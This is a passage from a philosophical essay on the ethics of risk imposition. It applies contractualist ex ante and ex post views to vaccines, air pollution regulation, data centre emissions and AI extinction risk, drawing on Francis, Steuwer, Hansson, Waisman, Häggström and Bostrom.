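Zameska also rejects Equal Treatment, for a reason unrelated to how deaths are bunched. Suppose you must either fire once at a person with a revolver that has a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Both options have an expected toll of one-sixth of a death, so Equal Treatment would let you choose either, but Zameska thinks you must destroy the box.

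The argument assumes that contractualists owe justification to actual people. If there is someone in the box, you have to endanger one of two people with equally strong complaints, and either choice is defensible. If the box is empty, firing the gun would put a real person at risk for nobody's benefit. Destroying the box is therefore never harder to justify than firing the gun, and five times out of six it is easier. The person facing the revolver will probably be fine, but the argument requires only that somebody definitely exists to make the complaint, not that they will definitely be harmed.

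This reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people. Destroying it would then kill almost seventeen people on average, compared with one-sixth of a person for the gun. Zameska grants that this result is very implausible but attributes it to the general refusal to aggregate, which causes similar trouble in cases without risk. That may be right, but, as Zameska also acknowledges, it is a reason to doubt the whole theory.

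Everyone who would die if AI wiped out humanity this year already exists, as do the people who breathe dirty air or drive on fast roads. Zameska's priority therefore doesn't favour any of these groups over the others. It does weaken the claims of people who might be born later, because nobody knows whether they will exist. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) likewise finds that efforts to prevent catastrophes typically give future people only extremely weak claims, on both the ex ante and ex post views. A contractualist who wants a strong case against risking extinction must base it mainly on the complaints of people alive today.

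### Why the vaccine can look worse than extinction

Francis describes a vaccine against a serious but non-fatal disease. It would go to a hundred million children, each of whom would face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death from it. About a hundred children would die. The chance that all of them survive is roughly e^(−100), a decimal with more than forty zeros before the first other digit. Compare this with a 10 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people. If a complaint against certain death counts as 1, and we leave aside the benefits for now, the strongest complaints are as follows:

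| Policy | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for 100 million children, risk of 1 in a million each | 0.000001 | Almost 1 | 100 |
| AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 800 million |
| AI that is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity | 0.1 | 1 | 800 million |
| AI with a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 8,000 |

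On the ex ante view, the complaint against the 10 percent extinction risk is a hundred thousand times as strong as the complaint against the vaccine. On the ex post view, if we discount complaints as Steuwer does, the complaint against the vaccine is ten times as strong as the one against the extinction risk. The vaccine will almost certainly kill a child, whose complaint has nearly full strength. AI will probably kill nobody, so even the worst-off person has a complaint at only a tenth of full strength.

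The same result follows with far fewer than a hundred million recipients. If each child faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance of at least one death passes 10 percent at about 105,000 children. The ex post complaint against vaccinating a single city with more children than that is stronger than the complaint against a one-in-ten chance of human extinction.

The ex post view thus becomes stricter about an independent risk as it spreads to more people, even if nobody's own risk changes. Steuwer turns this into an objection. Suppose that polluted groundwater will cost every Californian a little finger, and that a chemical would prevent this but give each of them an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. If the state government decides, the ex post view forbids the chemical, because there is a 63 percent chance that somebody will die. If Santa Barbara County decides for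 its 450,000 residents, the chance is only a little over 1 percent, and the ex post view may allow it. Every other small county could approve the chemical for the same reason, until the whole state had taken the risk that its government was forbidden to take. This problem doesn't arise with extinction, because if everyone lives or dies together, the chance that somebody dies is the same for one county as for the entire world, and adding people doesn't strengthen the ex post complaint.

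One could avoid these results by not discounting complaints at all. Zameska, for instance, interprets the ex post view as giving everyone who might die a full complaint, however unlikely their death. The complaint against extinction would then be as strong as the complaint against the vaccine. But a pedestrian with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being hit by an ambulance would have an equally strong complaint, so the ambulance could not take someone with a broken finger to hospital. This view can't help us compare risks of death, because it makes them all equally objectionable.

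Each policy has to be compared with its own alternatives, so the ranking of complaints in the table doesn't mean that the ex post view would permit AI and forbid vaccines. The numbers could still support a vaccine against a fatal disease, but a strict ex post contractualist seems committed to refusing Francis's vaccine, because the disease it prevents kills nobody. Francis finds that objection persuasive but not decisive. The children who die would have been better off without the vaccine, and someone might reasonably care more about what happens to them than about how good their odds looked beforehand.

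With AI, the alternative might be slower development, and someone may have a complaint against that. Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, but otherwise produces a cure in time to save exactly one patient, whose identity is unknown. Going more slowly would avoid the risk of extinction, but there is a 90 percent chance that someone would die whom the cure would have saved, so the strongest ex post complaint against going slowly is 0.9. The strongest complaint against full speed is 0.1. An ex post view that considers only the strongest complaint would therefore favor full speed, risking all eight billion lives to save one unknown patient.

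The ex ante view would not, because each person's chance of being that patient is about one in eight billion, compared with a 10 percent chance of dying with everyone else. The ex post view now leads us to neglect 800 million expected deaths because either everyone would die or no one would. This reverses the choice between Ted and the New Yorkers, where the ex ante view led us to neglect 800 deaths because nobody could say who would die.

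### What it costs to count the deaths

The obvious fix is to count expected deaths as well as the strongest complaint. The vaccine causes a hundred expected deaths and the risk of extinction causes 800 million. For the unknown patient, a slower approach means 0.9 expected deaths. By this count, the risk of extinction is eight million times worse than the vaccine, and nobody would accept it for the sake of one patient.

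But this brings back the problem with Gas. The 800 million is the sum of eight billion complaints of 0.1 each, not the loss of any one person in the ranking. A contractualist who adds those complaints together has to explain why the football viewers' complaints can't also be added together to justify leaving Jones under the electrical equipment.

Steuwer considers the reply that the viewers would only miss some football, while even a tiny risk of death is a risk of something terrible, so perhaps only risks of serious harm can add up to outweigh a serious harm. He objects that supporters of the ex ante view could use the same rule to protect the Californians in Wheel, so it would give nobody a reason to prefer the ex post view. The rule could also let trivial considerations settle matters of life and death. If we could save only one of two dying people, and saving one meant calling an ambulance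 that had a tiny chance of killing someone, we would have to save the other for that reason alone.

His remaining objection is that a statistical victim would still count for less than an identified one, though equal concern for both was a large part of the appeal of the ex post view. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of the match is as bad for a person as a one-in-forty-million chance of death. We should then spare a million viewers the interruption before we spare one person the risk, or we would be giving tiny risks far too much importance. But if viewers' complaints add up against tiny risks, enough viewers could outweigh forty million such risks, which amount to one expected death, even though no number of viewers could outweigh Jones, the identified victim.

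These objections are strongest when each person's risk is tiny, as it is in Gas. Steuwer allows contractualists to add up complaints that are reasonably close in strength to the ones they compete with. He suggests that a 50 percent chance of death is close enough to certain death. A 10 percent chance is a less clear case. Many philosophers who accept limited aggregation think that enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but that no number of headaches can. A 10 percent risk of death is much closer to a lost limb than to a headache, since Rüger's scale rates it half as bad as a paralysed leg. If these philosophers are right, a contractualist can add up eight billion complaints against a 10 percent risk of extinction and still refuse to add up the football viewers' annoyance.

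If the risk of extinction were one in a million, this solution would fail. Each person's complaint would be as weak as one about an everyday risk, and eight billion such complaints would amount to a serious objection only if they were added together in a way that contractualists reject. Contractualists would then need a principle from outside their theory, and Steuwer mentions one. Most people who believe in rights think that a government may override them to prevent a catastrophe, and he suggests that a large enough number of statistical victims could likewise override an individual's complaint. That would protect humanity, but it leaves open how many victims are enough and gives no reason to think that the complaints were measured correctly.

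Suikkanen tries to repair the ex post view without adding up different people's complaints. He lets each person complain about both the harm they suffer and the risk they had to live under. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still object to what they did. If it does fire, you have complaints about both the risk and your death. Adding these together is consistent with contractualism because they belong to the same person.

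Suikkanen applies this to the trapped miner. With a hundred other workers at risk, he would rescue the trapped man, because the man would otherwise die and also be abandoned by people who had assured him they would help. With a million others at risk, the safety work would save 20,000 lives on average. A policy of always paying for the rescue would then make everyone's life much more dangerous, and he thinks a worker who died under that policy would have the stronger complaint.

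Though Suikkanen doesn't discuss AI, his view would change the comparison with the vaccine. If companies take a 10 percent risk of extinction and nothing goes wrong, all eight billion survivors can still object that the companies gambled with their lives. A child who survives the vaccine has almost nothing to object to, since the risk was only one in a million. But his view doesn't specify how serious a complaint about risk is. Suikkanen regards this as an advantage, because some version of his view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be right. It also means the view can't settle the disagreement. Someone who gave very little weight to complaints about risk would still find the vaccine worse than the gamble with extinction.

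### Eight million New Yorkers and a hundred Texans

Francis thinks that contractualists and others who limit aggregation should openly add up small risks of death. In his main case, all eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying together, and a hundred Texans will certainly die unless you save them. You can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. The expected deaths are 800 in New York and 100 in Texas, but both standard views favour saving the Texans. The ex ante view does so because each New Yorker's risk is small, and the ex post view does so because there is only a one-in-ten-thousand chance that any New Yorker will die.

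Francis's argument for the New Yorkers starts with Ted and the lottery, where he takes it as obvious that we should save the 800. The New Yorkers' small claims must therefore count against Ted's large one. Next, he argues that the strength of a person's claim can't depend on how many other people share it. If it did, we would no longer be considering people one at a time, which was the point of limiting aggregation. So a New Yorker with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death has the same claim whether they might die alone or with everyone else in the city. Francis concludes that the New Yorkers' claims also count against the Texans', and that there are enough of them to outweigh the Texans' claims.

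Anyone who would save the 800 from the lottery therefore has to accept the same result for a shared risk or deny that claims are individual in this way. The result is harder to accept than Francis's argument may suggest. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, protecting the New Yorkers will save nobody, and a hundred people will die to prevent something that was never going to happen. This worry is weaker for a 10 percent risk from AI, where precaution would turn out to have been needed one time in ten.

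Francis distinguishes two kinds of strength that people usually treat as one, so that the football viewers' claims don't outweigh Jones's. The first determines whether a claim still counts against a much larger one. It depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, so even a tiny risk of death counts against certain death. The second determines whether a claim stops smaller claims from counting. It depends on the harm multiplied by its probability, so a tiny risk of death doesn't stop a broken finger from counting. We may therefore drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, although the journey slightly endangers pedestrians. Jones's pain is certain and severe, so it does stop the viewers' claims from counting.

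A drawback of Francis's view is that it may require us to spare everyone in Texas a migraine rather than save one Californian, chosen at random, from death, as long as there are enough migraines. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so the migraines count, and together they can outweigh the death. Francis defends this with the example of seat-back screens on aircraft. Using an older estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year from air pollution, and assuming that pollution is proportional to spending, he calculates that making the screens may kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people are sure that airlines should give up the screens. But if making them released a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, a ban would seem much more reasonable.

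Francis doesn't apply the view to AI, but it implies that a large risk of extinction should be judged quite differently from an everyday risk. If the risk is 10 percent, each person's claim is a tenth as strong as a claim against certain death, which is probably strong enough that small conveniences wouldn't count against it at all. The benefits of AI could then justify the risk only if they included something comparable, such as longer lives. If the risk is one in a million, enough small conveniences could outweigh it, just as they could outweigh the pollution from the screens. On Francis's view it doesn't matter whether people die separately or together, so the difference comes from the size of each person's risk.

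Francis is less sure what to do when some people know more than others. His rule for assigning claims uses each person's own estimate of the danger, and he defends it only for cases where the decision-maker and everyone at risk have the same information. A well-studied vaccine fits that condition better than an AI model that its developer has tested privately. If those tests showed a 10 percent risk while the public believed it was one in a million, Francis's rule would not settle which figure the company should use.

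## Air pollution: risks borne for other people's benefit

Francis's calculation about aircraft screens assumes that researchers can work out how many people a given amount of pollution kills. Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* explains that researchers model these deaths from estimates of how much polluted air people breathe and how much it raises their risk of various diseases. They can't count the deaths directly because death certificates don't list power station smoke as the cause.

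### From a chimney to a number of deaths

Most of the deaths come from fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Researchers begin with exposure. They combine readings from monitors and satellites with computer models of the atmosphere to estimate how many micrograms of particles a cubic metre of air contains in each place. They then need a risk curve, which shows how much more often people die at each level of pollution. It comes from studies that follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in dirtier and cleaner places, allowing for differences such as smoking and income. If RR is the death rate in polluted air divided by the rate in clean air, the share of deaths due to pollution is

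(RR − 1) / RR

If polluted air makes deaths from heart disease 1.25 times as common, the share of those deaths attributed to pollution is 0.25 / 1.25, or one-fifth. In a city where 5,000 people a year die of heart disease, researchers would attribute 1,000 of those deaths to the air.

The same method gives a figure for one chimney. Suppose a power station adds 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre to the air of a city of a million people, where 8,000 die each year, and each extra microgram raises the death rate by 0.8 percent. The power station then causes

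8,000 × 0.1 × 0.008 = 6.4

deaths a year, and each resident's added risk is about six in a million. Nobody has observed these six deaths. Random variation alone can easily move the city's annual total by 90 or so, which would hide them completely.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) uses three chemicals to explain why victims can be hard to identify. Each chemical gives cancer to five in every thousand people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so its victims can be identified. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 per thousand to 15. In a large enough group the increase is obvious, but no doctor can say which five of the fifteen patients would otherwise have stayed well. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 per thousand to 105, and in a group of a thousand nobody could distinguish the increase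 from chance. Fine particles mostly cause illnesses that are already common, such as heart and lung disease, so the victims of a single chimney are usually as hard to detect as the extra lung cancer patients.

Failing to find any deaths is therefore weak evidence of safety. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies can reliably detect a danger only if it raises an existing risk by at least a tenth. For a disease that kills one person in ten, studies could miss an added lifetime risk of one in a hundred, which is far above most proposed limits for acceptable risk (between one in 100,000 and one in a million). Human extinction leaves even less to observe, because it has never happened and nobody could study it afterwards.

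The worldwide totals also depend on the risk curve. The Health Effects Institute, which publishes State of Global Air, attributes 4.9 million of the 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to fine particles outdoors, 2.8 million to smoke in the home and 470,000 to ozone. These categories overlap, so they add up to slightly more than the total. *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reports on a model in which 136 low- and middle-income countries meet the World Health Organization's guideline for fine particles. The model gives 9.43 million fewer deaths in one year, nearly twice the Health Effects Institute's figure for outdoor particles in the whole world. Both estimates are in the millions, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that they use quite different risk curves, though they may also cover different years and sources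 of smoke.

### Pricing deaths among people who gain nothing

Almost 2.6 billion people live with pollution from solid fuels that they burn at home. Many have no cleaner way to cook, but they do at least benefit from the fire. Smoke from a power station, however, can drift across a state border to people who never use its electricity. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2026) examines risks that an industry imposes on people who are neither its customers nor its workers. Its main example is wastewater from power stations, which contaminates fish that local people catch and eat, but the argument applies equally to air pollution.

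American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to. They usually value each expected death avoided at about $10 million, a figure called the value of a statistical life. Waisman imagines a rule that would halve the risk of death for 100,000 people who live by fishing, from one in 50,000 to one in 100,000, saving one life on average. It would raise the electricity bills of 100,000 customers by $120 each, for a total cost of $12 million. He assumes that every fisher and customer would pay up to $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death. The rule fails a standard cost-benefit test because its $12 million cost exceeds its $10 million benefit.

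Rejecting the rule would make sense if the fishers were also the customers, because each of them would be paying $120 for safety they value at $100. But if they are different people, rejecting the rule leaves one group in danger to save another group money. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two cases the same. Waisman thinks this is a serious mistake, and he seems to be right.

His other objection is that the value of a statistical life leaves out part of the harm. He argues that the $100 payments measure only the harm to everyone who lives with the risk, and that regulators should also count the harm to whoever dies. This is less convincing. People pay to avoid a risk of death because they might die, so their payments already reflect that harm, and adding it again looks like double counting. The objection has more force on the ex post view, since the person who dies would hardly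 have given up their life for $100 or any other sum.

Comparing people one at a time can lead to a different decision from comparing totals. Waisman discusses both of the $12 million cases below, and the $9 million case reverses the pattern:

| Total cost | Who pays | Cost to each payer | Value to each fisher | Comparing totals | Comparing individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 100,000 customers | $120 | $100 | Reject the rule | Reject the rule |
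| $12 million | 1 million customers | $12 | $100 | Reject the rule | Adopt the rule |
| $9 million | 10,000 customers | $900 | $100 | Adopt the rule | Reject the rule |

If a million customers share the cost, none of them can reasonably refuse to pay $12 to give someone else protection worth $100. If only 100,000 share it, a customer could object that $120 is more than the protection is worth to any fisher. Waisman would probably still require the rule, because he thinks people have a right not to be endangered for someone else's benefit and that a difference of $2 million is too small to override that right.

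Waisman prefers the standard that an industry should reduce the risk as far as it can without going out of business. The fishers gain from every reduction and pay little or nothing for it, but they also use electricity, so they would lose if the whole industry closed. This standard could require spending far more than $10 million per life saved. Waisman accepts that because the people in danger gain nothing when a company saves money by doing less.

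### How American regulators have counted these deaths

American pollution limits often do not depend on whether the benefits exceed the costs. The Clean Air Act does not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set air quality standards by weighing costs against benefits, although the agency still calculates both. In February 2024 it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9 and estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. It valued the health benefits, mostly from preventing those deaths, at up to $46 billion and put the costs at about $600 million. Other laws require the best technology that an industry can afford. In 2015 the EPA limited the pollutants in power-station wastewater even though, by its own middle estimate, the rule would cost $479.5 million a year and bring benefits worth $463 million.

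In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit. In January 2026, in its analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had suggested more precision than the science supported, and said it would continue to estimate emissions. Since the costs to industry still appear in dollars, a rule whose main benefit is preventing deaths can now look as if it has only costs.

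Waisman also wants regulators to stop relying on the value of a statistical life when they decide how much pollution to allow, but he would replace it with a stricter duty. Uncertainty about the deaths is a poor reason to leave them out. Hansson argues that it would be irrational to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof. If official calculations left out uncertain harms, they would also leave out the risk of extinction from AI, which is far harder to estimate than deaths from smoke.

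### A fair exchange of risks

We can price deaths, or reduce them as far as an industry can afford, without explaining why a factory should be allowed to endanger its neighbours at all. Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be endangered by others. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive a car or heat a house, so he looks for the conditions under which it can be overridden.

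Most risk analysts would allow a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh its total harms. Hansson objects, using the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole may gain more than it loses, but the neighbours bear the whole health risk and get only a small share of the money. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who faces it could protect them, but it would also rule out traffic, because someone in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

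Drivers can justify the danger they create by accepting the same danger from others. Justifying factory pollution this way requires a more complicated exchange. Suppose you live near a factory that makes something you never buy, while a distant factory makes something you use every day. Someone who lives near the distant factory has no use for its product but buys from the factory near you. Each of you breathes smoke for the other's benefit, and both of you may be better off than if the two factories closed.

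An exchange like this can still be unfair. Hansson describes a society in which the upper class lives safely while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that a person's exposure to a risk must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". In a later version, which Waisman quotes, he adds that people must have as much influence over their exposure as everyone in the same position can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that such a system may also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. This matters for pollution, which is most dangerous to people with weak hearts or lungs.

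Waisman makes a similar argument for his fishers. One of them may gain nothing from the power station upstream, but if electricity in general is worth $5,000 a year to her and she would pay $1,000 to avoid the risk, she is $4,000 better off. The argument is weaker for a meat plant whose neighbours eat no meat. Waisman suggests they might still gain from living in an economy that permits such plants, provided a great many industries endanger people who don't use their products, but he admits he can't confirm this.

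Defining the system so broadly would let almost any polluter claim to be part of a good bargain, because modern life is worth so much to most people. Even a perfume factory that could easily clean up its smoke could make this claim. Waisman guards against this by excusing only the risk that an industry cannot remove without shutting down. Hansson later suggested that people should mostly exchange risks within one part of the economy, such as transport or health care, because nobody can keep track of who gains and loses across the whole economy.

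Much of the world's air pollution would fail Hansson's test. The Health Effects Institute finds that 36 percent of people breathe air with more than 35 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, seven times the World Health Organization's guideline. Many of them are poor and get few of the goods that the polluting factories make. Governments tolerate this, but that does not make it fair, so even if the risk from AI closely resembled the risk from air pollution, the resemblance would do little to justify it.

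### How far AI resembles a factory upwind

*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* sets out questions that Hermansson and Hansson devised for judging a risk, including who faces it, who benefits and what part each of them plays. The owners of a polluting factory make the decisions and take the profits, while the neighbours breathe the smoke. A few companies make the decisions about advanced AI, and they gain income and influence as soon as they sell a model. Everyone bears the risk of extinction from the start, but cures and other large benefits for people outside those companies may come years later or never.

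Häggström's taxi driver asks his passengers before he jumps, but nobody consulted the rest of humanity in an earlier case that Häggström describes. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, and the test went ahead, though they had written that further work was highly desirable.

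But it is unclear what asking everyone would involve. Patients can refuse medical treatment after hearing the risks, yet neither Häggström nor Hansson would give everyone a similar veto over risky projects. Hansson points out that you could then forbid me to drive through your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. Vetoes also fail when every option is risky, because a healthy person could forbid AI companies to risk their life and a dying patient could forbid governments to delay a cure.

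This difficulty counts against a veto over pollution as much as a veto over AI, so it doesn't distinguish the two. It is more useful to compare how much influence people have. Someone who lives near a planned factory may be able to speak at a hearing, go to court, vote for a stricter government or, as a last resort, move away. The democratic consent that Häggström wants for AI would give people some similar influence. He thinks the companies would need that consent even if their plans succeeded, because advanced AI is likely to upset every part of the labour market and transform society.

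Elections in the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, would still leave out most of the people in danger, since about 96 percent of the world's population lives elsewhere. Smoke also drifts between American states, but voters in all of them elect a federal government that can regulate it. There is no world government to do the same for AI, so Häggström calls for American regulation first and binding international agreements soon after.

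Unlike the factory, AI might benefit nearly everyone. If it does, people could accept the risk for their own sake, as they do with a vaccine. To pass Hansson's test, each person's gain would still have to exceed their risk, and the gains would have to be fairly shared. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, considers the same test for experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. These experiments could also benefit nearly everyone by helping to prevent a pandemic, but an accident could start one and kill people who had never heard of the laboratory.

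Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind, AI developers face the risk themselves. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the gamble equally good for everyone. Suppose the head of an AI company and an ordinary person each have forty years left to live, so that a 10 percent risk of extinction takes four years from each on average. After allowing for the chance of failure, AI might be worth ten years of life to the head of the company, who would gain great wealth and power, but only two years to the ordinary person. The head of the company would then have a net gain worth six years, and the ordinary person a net loss of two. Häggström's taxi driver would also die in the crash, but he still has no right to jump the gap without his passengers' agreement.

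People who share a danger don't always act to reduce it. Drivers in a smoggy city breathe their own exhaust, but each gets the full benefit of driving and suffers only a tiny part of the harm it does. Häggström sees the same pattern among AI companies. Their leaders have spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, so he doesn't think they are ignorant of it. He suspects they continue partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they expect somebody else to build the technology if they stop.

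Waisman's standard for polluters would not be enough for AI. He lets an industry impose whatever risk it cannot remove without closing, because he assumes that the people in danger would be worse off if it closed. That is nearly always true of electricity, but it is disputed for AI. If most people stood to lose more from the remaining risk than they gained from AI, they would be better off without the industry, even if it had taken every precaution it could take without closing.

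### Data centres

AI companies also pollute the air themselves. Their data centres use a lot of electricity, much of it generated by burning gas or coal, and many have diesel backup generators. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) traces these emissions from their source to the air people breathe, and then to illness and death. It estimates that American data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030, with total health costs of more than $20 billion a year. These figures cover data centres in general, so AI is responsible for only part of the harm.

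Averaged over the whole country, 1,300 deaths a year is a risk of about one in 260,000 for each person. But Han and colleagues found that the health costs per household could be 200 times as high in some communities as in others, and that poorer communities tend to suffer more. A gas turbine that powers a chatbot is like Hansson's Swedish factory, with customers all over the world. A family living beside it breathes far more of the smoke than a family a thousand miles away, but gets no more from the chatbot.

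Waisman's comparison of individuals suggests what companies owe these families. Suppose cleaner power would cost $2 billion a year and the companies passed this on to 500 million users. Each user would pay $4, while a family close to the turbines might gain protection worth hundreds of dollars, so few users could reasonably object. Han and colleagues also propose moving computing work to places and times in which generating the electricity does less damage to health. The EPA's January 2026 rule covers the kind of gas turbines that some developers install beside their data centres, so the agency stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from this pollution while the industry was causing more of them.

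Moving the work elsewhere does not reduce the risk of extinction, because a dangerous model threatens everyone wherever it runs. People who live next to a data centre face both this risk and air pollution, and solving one would not solve the other. If the whole industry ran on solar power, they could breathe clean air but would still be exposed to whatever its models might do.

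## Vaccination: risks borne for one's own benefit

People who live beside a gas turbine breathe its exhaust mainly for the benefit of others, whereas a vaccine usually protects the same person it puts at risk. A vaccine therefore passes the own-benefit test if, on average, it prevents more harm to that person than it causes.

The oral polio vaccine contains live virus in a weakened form. Very rarely, the virus regains its strength and paralyses the child who swallowed the vaccine, or someone in close contact with the child. This happens about once in every two to three million doses, while polio itself paralyses roughly one in 200 of the people it infects. Suppose one dose gives complete protection and carries a one-in-2.5-million risk of paralysis. It passes the test for any child whose chance of ever catching polio is greater than

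200 / 2,500,000 = 1 in 12,500

Where polio is common, nearly every child's chance is far higher than that. But polio stopped spreading in the United States in 1979, and over the next two decades the oral vaccine caused almost all of the country's cases, about eight a year. In 2000 American doctors switched to an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which can't cause polio. The oral vaccine was no more dangerous than before, but children needed it much less and a safer one was available.

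### Britain and the AstraZeneca vaccine

Britain had to make a similar decision in April 2021, much faster and with much less data. Over 30 million people had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, and health officials estimated that the vaccines had prevented at least 6,000 deaths. Doctors then began to report a very rare combination of blood clots and a low platelet count in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. The clots seemed to be more common in younger adults, but Covid-19 was far more dangerous to older ones.

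The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), by a Cambridge University group that specialises in explaining risk, compares the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. It assumes that the vaccine prevents 80 percent of such admissions. The benefit depends on how common the virus is, so there are separate figures for the infection rates of March 2021 (2 people in 10,000), February (6 in 10,000) and the peak of the winter wave (20 in 10,000). All the numbers below are per 100,000 people vaccinated:

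| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented at March's rate | At February's rate | At the winter peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

At March's rate, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for every clot it caused among people in their sixties. Among people in their twenties, it caused slightly more clots than the number of admissions it prevented. Pharmaceutical Technology's *AstraZeneca Vaccine and Blood Clots* quotes Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, giving journalists the same figures for the younger group on 7 April, 0.8 admissions prevented and 1.1 clots caused.

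On the same day, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the British government, changed its advice. JCVI (2021) preferred to offer healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine if one was available, though they could still choose AstraZeneca's to get protection sooner. It judged that the benefits of prompt vaccination far outweighed the risk for everyone aged 30 or over and for younger people with certain health conditions. It advised anyone who had already had a first dose to have the second, whatever their age, because nobody had reported this kind of clot after a second dose.

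Whether to take AstraZeneca's vaccine depended as much on the alternatives as on the risk of clots. If an equally good vaccine without that risk had been available to everyone immediately, AstraZeneca's would have been the worse choice at every age. But supplies were limited, and people who waited could catch the virus in the meantime. The Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) points out that the risk from the vaccine comes only once, while its benefit grows every week. The figures in the table therefore imply that, at March's infection rate, the longest worthwhile wait for a safer vaccine was less than two days for someone in their sixties, almost five weeks for someone in their thirties and 22 weeks for someone in their twenties.

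By the end of April the infection rate had fallen to 0.6 in 10,000, which lengthened the wait for people in their thirties to nearly 16 weeks. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that on 7 May the committee extended its advice to healthy people aged 30 to 39, provided this did not substantially delay their vaccination.

These calculations leave out long Covid and hospital stays outside intensive care, both of which would favour the vaccine. They also rest on very few cases of clotting. By 23 February 2022, the medicines regulator MHRA (2022) had received 438 reports of major clots with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Roughly 25 million people in Britain had received at least one dose, so this was nearly two reports per 100,000 people, more than the April estimate for any age group. Some of those clots may have had other causes, but the early estimates were probably too low. For people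 in their sixties, the vaccine's benefit to themselves would have outweighed the risk even if the risk had been ten times the estimate. For people in their twenties, the later count strengthens the case for offering an alternative.

### Protecting other people

Some adults under 30 had been given priority for a vaccine, including care workers and people who lived with someone with a weak immune system. This was partly to stop them from infecting vulnerable people. The committee preferred a different vaccine for them too, but the decision would have been harder without an alternative.

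Suppose that vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties causes 1.1 clots and prevents 0.8 intensive care admissions among them and one among older people. Comparing totals favours the vaccine, with 1.8 admissions prevented and 1.1 clots caused. But vaccinating the young people fails the own-benefit test, because each of them is slightly more likely to get a clot from the vaccine than to be kept out of intensive care by it.

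That gives young people a complaint, but on the ex ante view an older person might have a stronger one, depending on how many older people share the benefit. Each young person's net loss from vaccination is a 0.3-in-100,000 chance of serious harm. If 100,000 older people share the benefit, leaving the young unvaccinated would raise each older person's risk of needing intensive care by one in 100,000, so the older people's complaint is stronger. If a million share it, the increase is only a tenth as large, and the young people's complaint is stronger.

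Rubella vaccination is more clearly for other people's sake. The disease is usually mild in children but can badly harm an unborn baby. A boy gains little from his own injection, though other people's injections probably protected him before he was born. Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks can justify the vaccine to him, much as it justifies traffic. Many governments also compensate the few people whom vaccines seriously injure.

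### Surgery for a fatal disease

Air pollution seemed a closer match for AI than vaccination because a few companies profit from a danger to everyone. But Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a serious subject of research, now compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will, because the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this comparison from the point of view of people alive today. It rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player has no need to pull the trigger.

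About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other illnesses. If superintelligence could cure those illnesses and restore old people to youthful health, everyone alive would stand to gain enormously. Häggström's taxi passengers risk their lives to save five minutes and would be safe if they refused the jump, whereas Bostrom's patient is already dying. Bostrom responds to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

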